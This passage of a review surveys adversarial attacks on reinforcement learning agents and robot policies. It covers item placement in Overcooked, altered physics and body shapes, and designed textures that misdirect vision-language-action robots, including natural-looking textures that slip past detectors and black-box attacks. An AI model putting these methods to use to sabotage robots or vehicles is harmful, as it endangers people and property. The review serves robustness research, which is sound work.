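Wang and Liu tested their attack in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it out and carry it to a serving point. One policy controls both characters. It receives an exact map of the kitchen instead of camera images, with 26 numbers for each square, so any failure comes from how the policy responds to correct information.

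The attacker may change only the kitchen, and only before the game starts. The changed kitchen must be one that normal play could have produced. All the counters start empty, so there is nothing to move or take away, and the attacker can only add an onion or a dish to an empty counter or put some onions in an empty pot. The attacker could make three such changes.

Measuring the expected return for every possible arrangement would mean playing a huge number of games. Wang and Liu therefore record games in the normal kitchen and look for items that would make the policy less likely to repeat what it did there:

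$$\max_{\hat s^e_0}\ -\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\pi(a^*_t\mid s^a_t,\hat s^e_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(s^e_0,\hat s^e_0)\le\epsilon$$

Here $a^*_t$ is the action the policy rated highest at step $t$ of a recorded game, $s^a_t$ is the state of the characters, and $\hat s^e_t$ is the kitchen as it would look with the extra items. Even this would take many calls to the network, so they estimate it from the gradient:

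$$J(\hat s^e_0)=\sum_t \frac{\partial\,\pi(a^*_t\mid s^a_t,s^e_t)}{\partial s^e_t}\,\big(s^e_0-\hat s^e_0\big)$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the chosen action's probability is to each number in the map, and the bracket contains the numbers that the new items change. A high $J$ means the items should make the usual actions much less likely. One gradient per recorded step is enough to score every possible placement. Each item changes its own part of the map, so Wang and Liu score the items separately and combine the best ones.

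This estimate is crude because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an onion is either on the counter or not. Adding up separate scores also misses pairs of items that do harm only together. The recorded games come from a kitchen where nothing has gone wrong, so the estimate ignores whatever follows the agent's first mistake.

A filter then removes any placement that appeared in the recorded games more often than a set threshold. If the agent regularly leaves onions on one counter, another onion there is unlikely to disrupt it. The remaining kitchens are ones that the rules allow but the agent rarely creates. Many such kitchens seem to exist. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had already noticed that Overcooked agents may fail when irrelevant dishes are on the counters, even without an attacker. They suggest that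 once training has found a routine that earns reward, the agent has no incentive to explore other situations.

### How far the scores fell

Wang and Liu attacked two kinds of agent on six kitchen layouts. *Self-play* agents learn with one policy controlling both characters. *Fictitious co-play* agents learn alongside a pool of previously trained partners, so they encounter a wider range of situations. The pool contained four partners, each saved at three levels of skill. There were five agents of each kind, all trained for 10 million steps.

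The attack produced ten arrangements of items for each agent. These were compared with 40 random arrangements and 40 designed against the other four agents. Each agent played 100 games of 800 steps with each arrangement. The designed items reduced the score in every layout, and self-play agents scored close to zero in two of them. Items designed against another agent did less harm than items designed against the agent itself, but more than random ones.

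Exact scores are available for agents that had trained for a further 8 million steps:

| Layout | Self-play, no items | Random items | Designed items | Co-play, no items | Random items | Designed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 | 365.6 | 234.7 | 121.3 |
| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 399.2 | 75.8 | 19.4 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 327.6 | 44.5 | 37.7 |
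| Double Counters | 304.7 | 29.8 | 9.3 | 324.4 | 37.8 | 6.6 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 307.6 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Clear Div. | 549.5 | 23.5 | 4.9 | 631.0 | 45.6 | 5.1 |

A soup normally earns 20 points in this game. In the Cross layout, the self-play agents went from making about 20 soups a game to making one every four games.

Before the extra 8 million steps, the co-play agents resisted the attack better, which Wang and Liu attribute to the agents' more varied training. Those steps were all self-play, and afterwards the co-play agents had a large advantage only in Coordination Ring. They may have lost some robustness by practising a single routine.

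### What is left for the word "adversarial"?

Random items reduced the self-play agents' scores by between 74% and 96%, while designed items reduced them by between 88% and 99%. In Double Rings, the gap between random and designed items is small enough to be due to chance for both kinds of agent. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, random noise as large as the attacker's pattern had little effect.

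An attacker therefore doesn't need any knowledge of the policy to do most of this damage, since leaving a few onions and plates around has a good chance of ruining the agent's work. These agents are better described as brittle than as deceived. Wang and Liu themselves describe the failures as mostly a loss of skill in unfamiliar situations, and they found that random items do more harm once the filter has removed the familiar placements.

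Still, designing the items does make them more harmful. In the Cross layout, the self-play agents scored seven times as much with random items as with designed ones. Items designed against one agent also don't work equally well against another, as they should if only unfamiliarity mattered. The gradient evidently reflects weaknesses of the individual network. The difference between random and designed items is clearest for the co-play agents in Coordination Ring, which kept 64% of their score with random items and 33% with designed ones. The design can make much difference only if the agent can cope with random items.

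A tougher test would compare the gradient with trial and error. An attacker with a simulator could try 40 random arrangements and keep the most damaging one. The averages in the table don't show how well this would work, because that depends on how much scores vary between arrangements. The self-play agents in Cross kept 9% of their score on average with random items. They might have kept 9% in every kitchen, or played normally in one kitchen in eleven and failed completely in the rest. Trial and error would do much better in the second case.

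### Confused or obstructed?

Wang and Liu's method depends on an assumption about successful attacks:

$$|\hat s^e_t-s^e_t|\ \ge\ |\hat s^e_0-s^e_0|$$

The assumption is that the attacked kitchen never becomes more like the normal one than it was at the start. This lets the estimate treat the added items as present at every step. Wang and Liu say the assumption also implies that the items do not directly hinder the agent.

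It is doubtful that the items persist while an agent keeps working. A soup takes three onions, so an onion left in a pot goes into the first soup and is gone once somebody serves it. An agent can also pick up a stray onion and cook it. The items stay in place mainly when the agent has already stopped functioning, so their persistence may be a consequence of the failure. The estimate can also overrate the effect of an item that the agent would clear away within seconds.

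The claim about obstruction doesn't follow from the inequality, because a lorry parked across the lane would also stay put. Other evidence shows that clutter on the counters leaves Overcooked playable. The characters don't walk on counters, so an onion there can't block their path. Knott and colleagues wrote tests for Overcooked agents, some of which put an unlikely number of objects on the counters. A hand-written planning program passed 86% of the tests involving unusual states, while none of their deep reinforcement learning agents scored above 65%. Wang and Liu's own retrained agents also kept much of their score under attack.

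Some items probably get in the way. If the characters pass things across a counter, a dish sitting there takes up the space. If a pot already holds one onion, the agent's usual third onion no longer fits. To measure this, researchers could adapt Gleave and colleagues' test with the blinded runner by leaving the items in the kitchen but deleting them from the map that the policy receives. If the score recovers, the items were confusing the agent, and if it doesn't, they were obstructing it.

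### Moving the traffic

Other attacks make the agent's situation worse. In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) changed the positions and speeds of the cars surrounding a simulated driver on a four-lane motorway. In a second game, where a bird flies between obstacles, they moved the obstacles up or down.

Their attack uses the *critic*, a network that many training algorithms build alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come. If $V(x)$ is the critic's prediction for observation $x$, the attack computes

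$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x V(x)\rVert}$$

If the critic is roughly linear nearby, this is the observation at distance $\varepsilon$ from the real one that lowers the prediction most. The simulator then rearranges the traffic so that $x'$ becomes true. This requires each number in the observation to correspond to something the simulator can move, such as a car's position. A camera image would be much harder to turn into a real arrangement of cars.

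Schott and colleagues rearrange the traffic at every step, so their perturbation isn't fixed, but one of their comparisons helps to explain fixed attacks. When they computed perturbations in the same way but used them only as false observations, leaving the real traffic unchanged, the perturbations did less harm.

False observations were also more effective when they attacked the policy network, making the driver's preferred action less likely, while real changes were more effective when they attacked the critic. That makes sense, since a false observation has to change a decision to cause harm, whereas a car that moves into the driver's path is dangerous even if the driver responds perfectly. Wang and Liu's attack targets the policy, which suits their assumption that the items only confuse the agent. An attacker willing to obstruct the agent might do better by targeting the critic.

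For small changes, the critic attack also did more harm than adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. For large changes, the trained adversaries did more harm, but the traffic became much less realistic. Part of any fall in score here comes from harder driving conditions, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how easily the policy is fooled. It is also unclear how well a one-off version would work, because cars rearranged before a drive soon move apart again.

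### True readings, wrong responses

Altered physics leaves the agent's observations accurate. As a car approaches an icy bend, its camera and speedometer still give correct readings. The policy outputs the steering angle that worked for this view in training, but on ice that angle no longer takes the car round the bend.

The agent on a line, which at each step tries to move a fraction $k$ of the way from its position $x_t$ to 0, shows how this differs from a false reading. Suppose its readings are correct, but the surface multiplies every movement by $g$:

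$$x_{t+1}=x_t-g\,k\,x_t=(1-gk)\,x_t$$

With $k=0.5$ and 10% less grip, so that $g=0.9$, the agent covers 45% of the remaining distance at each step instead of 50%. It still reaches its goal, whereas a constant false reading of 0.4 keeps it 0.4 away permanently. But if $g$ rises above 4, each step overshoots by more than the last. With $g=5$, an agent that starts at 1 goes to $-1.5$, then to 2.25, and so on.

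Changed physics may therefore do no harm until the change exceeds the margin for error in the learned response. This agent has a wide margin, much wider than that of a robot balancing on one leg.

### Searching for harmful physics

The dynamics attack by Xiao and colleagues, in which one reinforcement learning agent looks for physical settings that make another fail, aims at a particular end state $s'_t$:

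$$M'=\arg\min_{M}\ \big\lVert s'_t-\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid\pi,M,s_0]\big\rVert$$

$M$ stands for the physical settings, and $s_t$ is the victim's state at step $t$ under those settings. The attacker's reward is 1 divided by the remaining distance. Each setting could change by at most 10%.

They tested the attack on two simulated robots and a simulated racing car, and compared it with trying settings at random under the same limit. The table shows the remaining distance to the target state, so lower is better for the attacker:

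| Victim | What changes | Random search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 32 mass and inertia values | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 20 mass and inertia values | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| Car in the TORCS simulator | 10 values for road friction and bumps | 25.02 | 22.75 |

The attacker got Hopper almost exactly to the target, which fits the idea that a one-legged robot has little margin for error. For the car, the trained attacker did only 9% better than random search. Distances can't be compared between rows because the states contain different quantities. The comparison also leaves out where each victim ends up under normal physics, so it is hard to say how much control the attacker had over the car and HalfCheetah.

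The choice of targets made the task easier, because each target was a state that the victim had already reached in a run with abnormal physics and so was known to be reachable that way. The Hopper result shows that small changes to a body can cause one particular fall, but not that an attacker could cause any fall they chose.

Changes to a robot's shape can be just as damaging. In *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) altered the length or thickness of a simulated robot's body parts and kept the new shape throughout the walk. They found the shapes by an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate shapes and keeps the ones that earn the least reward. Each candidate walked 50 times, so the search for the two-legged Walker2d, with 14 candidates per generation over 100 generations, took at least 70,000 simulated walks.

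Length changes of at most 5% reduced Walker2d's reward by 82% and the four-legged Ant's by 60%. The search lengthened Walker2d's right thigh by 4.8% and shortened its left by 4.7%, which threw it off balance. Changes in thickness hardly affected Ant. The two-legged Humanoid was the most fragile. Changes of 1% in either length or thickness reduced its reward significantly, and changes of 10% left it with almost none.

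The robot's joint sensors still report the correct angles, but the same angles now put its feet in different places. Few attackers could lengthen a robot's thigh unnoticed, and Azakami and colleagues are more concerned about corrosion, dents and material stuck to the surface. They propose the search as a way to find weaknesses in advance. For that purpose, it would have been useful to test random shapes as well, as was done with random items in Overcooked. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a typical 5% manufacturing error would make Walker2d fall, or only the worst possible one.

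### Feeling the difference

A robot can notice that its legs aren't moving as expected, even if it can't see the extra weight on its back. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a four-legged robot's body mass and joint limits from its last 20 observations and actions. A walking policy then uses the estimate. In simulation, the estimate adjusted to a sudden change within 0.4 seconds. A real Unitree Go2, which weighs 15.7 kg, kept walking with a 5 kg load, and with one leg locked, when policies that didn't adapt failed.

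This works because the observations are true, so a history of them contains evidence about the physics, and a fixed change lasts long enough for the robot to measure it. Real robots can also cope with some sudden changes in friction. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), a four-legged Spot robot moved over plexiglass covered in soapy water. It slipped, and at one point hit the ground with a knee, but stayed upright.

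Neither test involved an attacker looking for the worst case, and the training had prepared both robots for this kind of change. Li and colleagues had varied the load from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above it, so 5 kg was well within the range. Their network estimates only the properties it was trained to estimate, which don't include leg length. Even a correct estimate can come too late, because a car at 20 metres per second covers 8 metres in 0.4 seconds, which may be the whole length of an icy patch.

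## Do fixed textures and objects defeat current robot policies?

Fixed textures and objects often defeat robot policies in simulation, and sometimes on real robots. Repainting one plate or bowl lowered the average success rate of two large robot policies from 90.0% to 48.4%. In another study, a patterned cube or cylinder drew a real robot's gripper to itself instead of its target in 50% to 73% of trials. The second result is more relevant here because that robot's policy was trained with reinforcement learning, while most of the other policies attacked this way learned by copying demonstrations.

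### Policies that learn by imitation

A *visuomotor policy* turns camera images directly into a robot's movements. A *vision-language-action policy*, or VLA, also takes a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", so one network can do many jobs. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, which is open source, chooses each part of a movement from 256 possible values, much as a language model chooses words. Another VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, produces a short sequence of continuous movements at a time.

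According to *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), most VLA policies still learn mainly by supervised imitation. Attacks on them are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning agents only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, because both are neural networks that act on images in a closed loop. But imitation data mostly shows tasks going well, so a policy trained on it may have learned little about recovering from its own mistakes.

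### Staying in view of a moving camera

The policy trained by reinforcement learning is a fairly small network that steers a gripper towards a can of tomato soup, using only a camera mounted on the gripper. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained it with PPO in a simulator and then put a mustard bottle with a specially designed texture in the scene.

The camera moves with the gripper, so the bottle can drop out of view, just as a roadside sign does when a car drives past it. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a goal that keeps the bottle visible. Their texture pulls the gripper towards the bottle, so each wrong movement brings the camera closer to the texture that caused it.

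The attack's success depended mostly on this choice of goal. With the targeted texture, the robot failed to reach the can in 81.8% of simulated episodes and went to the bottle in 80.4%. With a texture designed only to make the robot's actions as wrong as possible, the robot failed in just 15.2%. It would swerve, lose sight of the bottle and then recover.

The second texture is also a rough control. It attracted the gripper in only 0.04% of episodes, so a strangely coloured bottle doesn't attract the gripper by its presence alone. All the episodes began from positions where the policy could normally succeed.

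Distance also makes the attack harder, because fine details disappear when the camera is far away. Lee and colleagues designed the coarse parts of the texture first, using distant views, and then added detail using closer ones. This drew the gripper to the bottle more often than working on all distances at once (73.7%) or starting with the close views (67.0%).

They also compared a solid object with a flat patch designed in the same way. Seen almost face-on, the object attracted the gripper in 78% of episodes and the patch in 73%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the object still succeeded in 34.2% of episodes but the patch in only 10.6%, because a flat pattern looks much narrower from the side. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in flat patches used to attack VLAs. Changing the camera angle reduced the failure rate caused by a flat patch from 100% to 67.4%,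 while textures wrapped around an object still caused failure in more than 80% of episodes.

### One texture for ten tasks

To attack a robot that does many jobs, an attacker also needs one fixed texture to work across tasks with different instructions, layouts and correct movements. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one repainted object could disrupt a whole set of tasks.

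They used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks grouped into suites of ten. For each policy and suite, they designed one texture for a plate and another for a bowl, aiming to make the robot move its gripper upwards. The method traces how the surface colours affect the policy's actions, then adjusts the colours using examples from all ten tasks.

The table gives success rates in per cent, each from 100 episodes. The random textures are unoptimised noise on the same object.

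| Policy and suite | No attack | Random, plate | Random, bowl | Designed, plate | Designed, bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 84 | 80 | 53 | 53 | 25 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 80 | 67 | 62 | 58 | 29 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial | 99 | 97 | 98 | 33 | 40 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, Goal | 97 | 97 | 95 | 77 | 72 |

Random noise barely affects $\pi_{0.5}$, so nearly all of its losses come from the design of the texture, but noise alone accounts for about 40% of OpenVLA's average drop. OpenVLA resembles the Overcooked agents in this respect, since a few randomly placed onions and dishes could stop them from working.

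Tex3D, an earlier attack, prepares a separate texture for each task, so comparing it with the shared-texture attack gives a rough idea of how much sharing a texture weakens the attack. The difference is small on the Spatial suite, where $\pi_{0.5}$ failed 71.8% of the time with separate textures and 60 to 67% with a shared one. On Goal, it failed 69.7% of the time with separate textures and 23 to 28% with a shared one. Part of this gap may arise because those Tex3D textures could push the robot in any direction, while the shared ones had to push it upwards.

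#### Disruption without control

Dai and colleagues also measured how far the textures pushed the robot in the intended direction, by comparing the action the policy chose at each step with the one it would have chosen from the same position without the new texture. On a scale where 1 is the strongest upward command, the textures pushed $\pi_{0.5}$ upwards by 0.05 to 0.18 on average. The effect on OpenVLA never exceeded 0.03. OpenVLA's lowest success rate, 25%, came with a slight average push downwards, so the texture made it fail more often without steering it in the intended direction.

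Even with $\pi_{0.5}$, the attack worked much better in some directions than in others. In the Spatial suite, when the plate carried a texture designed to push the gripper up, the policy succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 91% for a texture designed to push it down. Sideways, forward and backward pushes fell in between. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, since a gripper has to go down to pick things up and a downward push often matches the movement it was about to make. But the downward texture also produced a much smaller push, of 0.027. This method would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted to drive the gripper into the table.

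### Textures that look natural

An optimised texture often looks odd, so somebody may notice it and remove the object. In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for natural-looking textures that could pass as an ordinary tablecloth by searching the images that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can produce.

A second network proposes starting points for the image generator. A filter discards images with unnatural colours or too much fine detail, and the rest are used in simulated trials of the robot policy. The proposal network then learns from how badly the robot did, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The robot policies under attack were trained by imitation learning.

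Xia and colleagues tested $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on four LIBERO suites. Their main measure is the *clean-conditioned attack success rate*, or cASR:

$$\text{cASR}=\frac{\sum_i C_i\,(1-A_i)}{\sum_i C_i}$$

For each episode $i$, $C_i$ is 1 if the policy succeeds without the attack, and $A_i$ is 1 if the policy succeeds under attack. The measure is the share of normally successful episodes that fail under attack, so failures on tasks the robot can't do anyway don't count as successful attacks.

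| Texture | cASR | Success rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random natural picture | 19.7% | 79.2% |
| UADA, an earlier patch | 40.2% | 56.2% |
| UPA, an earlier patch | 41.8% | 54.2% |
| UPA-RFAS, an earlier patch | 44.7% | 52.5% |
| DMT-Attack | 57.9% | 40.0% |

Without an attack, the success rate averaged 84.2% over the eight combinations of policy and suite. The best earlier patch comes from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which aimed for a single pattern that would work on many models.

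The cASR counts episodes that change from success to failure but ignores those that change from failure to success, so it is above zero even for a change that merely shuffles which episodes succeed. Random pictures had a cASR of 19.7% but lowered the success rate by only five points. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT normally succeeded in 18 of 30 episodes. With a random picture, 6of those 18 failed, giving a cASR of 33.3%, but 8 of the 12 episodes that had failed before now succeeded, raising the total to 20. DMT-Attack's lead doesn't depend on this weakness, because DMT-Attack also has the lowest success rate in the table, 12.5 points below the best earlier patch.

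The "clean" condition is not entirely clean either, because Xia and colleagues put a plain black, white or red image in the texture's place to keep the comparison even. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 60% of the Object tasks with this image present, compared with 98.3% in Chen, Huang and colleagues' tests, which had no such image. The two groups may have set up the policy differently, but the plain image may itself lower the success rate considerably. If so, the cASR measures only the additional harm caused by the texture's pattern.

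The results also varied widely, from 100% for OpenVLA-OFT on Object to 20.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on Goal. Dai and colleagues likewise found $\pi_{0.5}$ harder to disrupt on Goal than on Spatial. Xia and colleagues give a 95% interval of 51.9 to 63.9% for their average, compared with 38.7 to 50.7% for the best earlier patch. These intervals reflect chance variation in the test episodes but not in the search, and another run of the search might find a better or worse texture.

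The main test used new starting positions but the same tasks on which Xia and colleagues had selected the textures. When they selected on five tasks and tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on the other five, DMT-Attack had a cASR of 34.7%, compared with 29.7% for UADA, the best of the earlier patches in this test. If this test covered all four suites, it had at most 60 episodes, so DMT-Attack led by about three episodes. Random coloured noise achieved only 1.7%, so the textures do disrupt unfamiliar tasks, but their advantage over older patches is much less certain on those tasks.

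DMT-Attack textures are less conspicuous than the older patches, at least to software. A detector set to raise a false alarm on about 5% of normal scenes flagged 45% of scenes with a DMT-Attack texture and at least 97.5% of scenes with the older patches.

### Fixed to the scene or to the picture?

Lee and colleagues' bottle stands in one place in the scene, like the roadside sign, but Dai and colleagues' texture is fixed to a plate or bowl that can move during the task.

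Xia and colleagues present DMT-Attack as an attack with tablecloths, but their main experiment puts every texture in the same upper-left region of the image. That makes it a kind of universal perturbation, though it replaces part of the image instead of adding a faint pattern to all of it.

The distinction matters less than usual for LIBERO's main camera, which doesn't move. A cloth lying still on the table would also occupy the same pixels throughout, except when the arm passed in front of it. But both policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a real cloth would shift about in that camera's view, unlike a patch tied to an image region.

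The comparison between methods is fair because all of them had the same placement. The 57.9% figure could be higher or lower with a real tablecloth, which might cover more of the table than the patch did, but the robot would see it less consistently. Repeating the test with the same textures rendered on a simulated table would show how much the placement matters.

### From the simulator to a real arm

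Neither UniTexture nor DMT-Attack was tested on a physical robot in these studies. Lee and colleagues tested their attack on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, using patterned cubes and cylinders. The robot had to reach the soup can in the first setting and a cube in the second. They ran 30 trials with each object in each setting.

| Setting and object | Went to the object, simulation | Went to the object, real robot | Missed its target, real robot |
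|---|---|---|---|
| First, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| First, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Second, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Second, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The attack's success rate was 3 to 23 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation. Each real-robot figure comes from only 30 trials, so it could be off by more than 15 points. The column for missed targets is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues report no trials with an ordinary cube or cylinder, and a real robot sometimes misses even without an attack. Ordinary error is less likely to explain why the robot went to the wrong object more than half the time.

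Hiding part of the object weakened the attack without stopping it. With 40 to 70% of the object covered, the gripper still went to it in 43% of trials in the first setting and 37% in the second, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on any one part of the texture being visible. Moving the object during the task had a similar effect. Steady dim or bright light left the rate between 47 and 57%, but changing light from a monitor reduced it to 37% and 33%.

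Chen, Huang and colleagues tested VLAs with a real Franka arm and 3D-printed objects. Their textures caused failure in about 67% of trials when the object's position varied, compared with 41 to 51% for flat patches. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a patterned ball with a 3 cm radius that need not be part of the task. In simulation, the ball reduced the average success rates of two VLAs by 31.2% and 39.9%. They report that roughly four fifths of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot.

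### What the attackers had to know

| Attack | Texture fixed to | What the attacker used | Victim learned by | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | An object standing in the scene | The policy's weights | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | A plate or bowl | The policy's weights | Imitation | No |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | An object in the task | The policy's weights | Imitation | Yes |
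| Xia and colleagues | A region of the image | Attention maps and trial runs | Imitation | No |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues | A small ball | Trial runs only | Imitation | Yes |

Xia and colleagues call their attack grey-box. It needs no gradients, but it uses maps of which parts of the image the policy attends to, which come from inside the network. Yang, Liu and colleagues needed only the robot's behaviour. They changed all the ball's colours slightly at random, ran the task with the change and with its opposite, and moved the colours towards whichever did more harm. Working without information from inside the network took them more computing time, about a week on a powerful graphics processor.

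A texture designed on one policy can also work on another. Lee and colleagues' bottle attracted the gripper in 79% of episodes on the network they designed it for, and in 57 to 71% on three other architectures they hadn't used to design it.

Transfer between VLAs is less dependable. Dai and colleagues' textures for $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 26 to 61%, partly because OpenVLA is sensitive to any unusual bowl. Their textures for OpenVLA left $\pi_{0.5}$ at 92 to 97%. Chen, Huang and colleagues found more transfer from OpenVLA to $\pi_{0.5}$, with $\pi_{0.5}$ failing in 28 to 37% of episodes, so transfer depends on the attack method as well as the pair of policies.

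Attackers can obtain robot policies more easily than those of the self-driving cars discussed earlier, because developers have published the weights of OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. Even a company that keeps its own VLA secret may have built it on a public model. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes patches designed using only that public model, without access to the robot policy built on it.

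### Does refining a policy by reinforcement learning help?

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve VLAs trained by imitation. According to *VLAW* (2026), the standard methods need so many practice runs that researchers have mostly tested them in simulation. Nobody appears to have published a test of a fixed adversarial texture on a policy trained this way. The closest evidence comes from ordinary changes to the scene.

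Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained one copy of OpenVLA on demonstrations and refined another with PPO. Both learned to put objects on a plate, with 16 different table surfaces during training. The table gives their success rates in new conditions:

| Condition | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unfamiliar table | 71.9% | 84.4% |
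| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The PPO policy did better in every row, but its success rate was also higher to begin with. An unfamiliar table lowered its success rate by 9.4 points and the imitation policy's by 6.2. The strong texture over the objects and arm eliminated about a third of the PPO policy's successes and a slightly smaller share of the imitation policy's. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those it saw in training. Only the unfamiliar table stayed the same throughout an episode, because the program cropped the overlaid textures differently at every step.

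Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, also found that ordinary PPO could be improved by adding training goals that specify which visual changes should alter the robot's actions. Average success in unfamiliar scenes rose by 9.1 points for OpenVLA and 16.6 for $\pi_{0.5}$.

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference in the last row of the table. The PPO policy had learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the imitation-trained policy tended to carry on as if the grasp had not failed. Retrying might help against a texture that causes an occasional wrong movement, but it would help less against an object like Lee and colleagues' bottle, which is still in front of the camera when the robot tries again.

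## Are fixed perturbations easier to interpret?

Fixed perturbations are easier to test than per-frame ones, because an experimenter can move or remove the change and run the episode again. They aren't reliably easier to describe, and a description of the change often doesn't explain why the policy fails. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people try to interpret both kinds of attack on the same agent, so the claim that fixed perturbations are easier to interpret is still a hypothesis.

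### Three claims in one

People who call a perturbation interpretable may mean that they can describe it. "The camera points five degrees too low" is a description, unlike a list of 28,224 pixel changes. Perturbations made of objects are easier to describe because most objects have names.

They may instead mean that one lasting cause explains the whole episode. The agent on a line stops 0.4 from its goal because every reading is off by 0.4. A per-frame attack on a 1,000-step episode can involve 1,000 different perturbations, each with its own effect.

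The most ambitious claim for fixed perturbations is that they reveal what the policy has learned to rely on. A fixed perturbation has to work in many views, so it should depend on something the policy responds to in general. A per-frame perturbation has to work only once, so it can exploit details that change from frame to frame, such as the exact brightness of a few pixels along an edge.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, make this argument about image classifiers. Their attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

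$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]+L_{\text{reg}}$$

The function $A$ puts $\delta$ into the image $x$ at location $l$ under the distortion $t$. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier $C$ labels the result $y_{\text{target}}$, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises fine-grained patterns. The attacker doesn't control $x$, $t$ or $l$, so $\delta$ has to work for any of their values.

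A perturbation that works across many views isn't necessarily meaningful to a person. For example, a network might react to a particular arrangement of fine stripes wherever it appears. A pattern built from those stripes would work in every view and still look like noise.

### Can people describe the change?

An attacker who searches only among things with names will always find something describable. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, let their attacker change a few settings of a simulated world, such as the weather, the position of the camera or the shape of a race track. They write these settings as a list of numbers $\mu$ and count an attack as successful if

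$$Q(A,E_\mu)\le\epsilon$$

where $Q$ is the score of agent $A$ in the world $E_\mu$, and $\epsilon$ is a pass mark. Instead of looking for the single worst $\mu$, they try to learn the whole distribution of settings that make the agent fail. They try many random settings, keep the 100 worst, and train a generative network to produce more like them.

An engineer can learn more from this than from one bad example. A single crash with a tilted camera in the rain could be due to the tilt, the rain or bad luck. If a hundred crashes happen with similar tilts in all kinds of weather, the tilt is the likely cause.

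Hamdi and colleagues tested a driving network in the CARLA simulator, varying the camera's height, its tilt and the weather. A combination of these settings counted as a failure if the car completed no more than three of five trips. Random combinations failed 8% of the time on straight roads and 48% on longer routes, while those from the trained generator failed every time. The weather mattered least, and small changes to the camera's height and tilt were enough to cause failure. This diagnosis is useful, although the network had learned by imitating human drivers, not by reinforcement learning.

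In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning by searching for the environment settings in which agents with good average scores do worst.

We may learn little about an agent even from a failure that we can describe. When Hamdi and colleagues attacked a racing drone, their search found track features that would trouble any pilot. It produced tracks with very sharp turns and, on tracks too simple to include them, put the gates very close together.

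The descriptions in these studies come from the list of settings and have little to do with the settings staying fixed. Every result of a search over three settings describes only those three, and the search can't find a failure that depends on anything else.

Patterns optimised pixel by pixel don't have this advantage, even when they have to work in many views. Casper and colleagues made some patches by optimising pixels directly and others by adjusting the internal values of an image generator. Both kinds had to work on many images, at many locations and under the same distortions, and both were penalised for fine detail. The pixel patches still had more fine-grained texture and fewer coherent objects. For example, a generated patch that made the classifier label bees as flies contained clearly visible coloured circles, whereas the pixel patch for the same task had no feature as easy to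 name. The generator evidently did more to make the patches describable than the requirement to work across many images and locations, though Casper and colleagues judged the patches' appearance mostly by eye.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning may be even harder to interpret. Interpretability researchers studied a network trained with PPO to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They tried to create images that strongly activate chosen parts of the network. This often yields recognisable shapes with image classifiers, but here it yielded only clouds of colour. Requiring the images to work when shifted by a few pixels didn't help. The researchers suspect that the network wins by detecting small configurations of pixels, because the game doesn't require more sophisticated vision. An attacker's pattern against such a network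 would be unlikely to look like an object.

### Moving the change or taking it away

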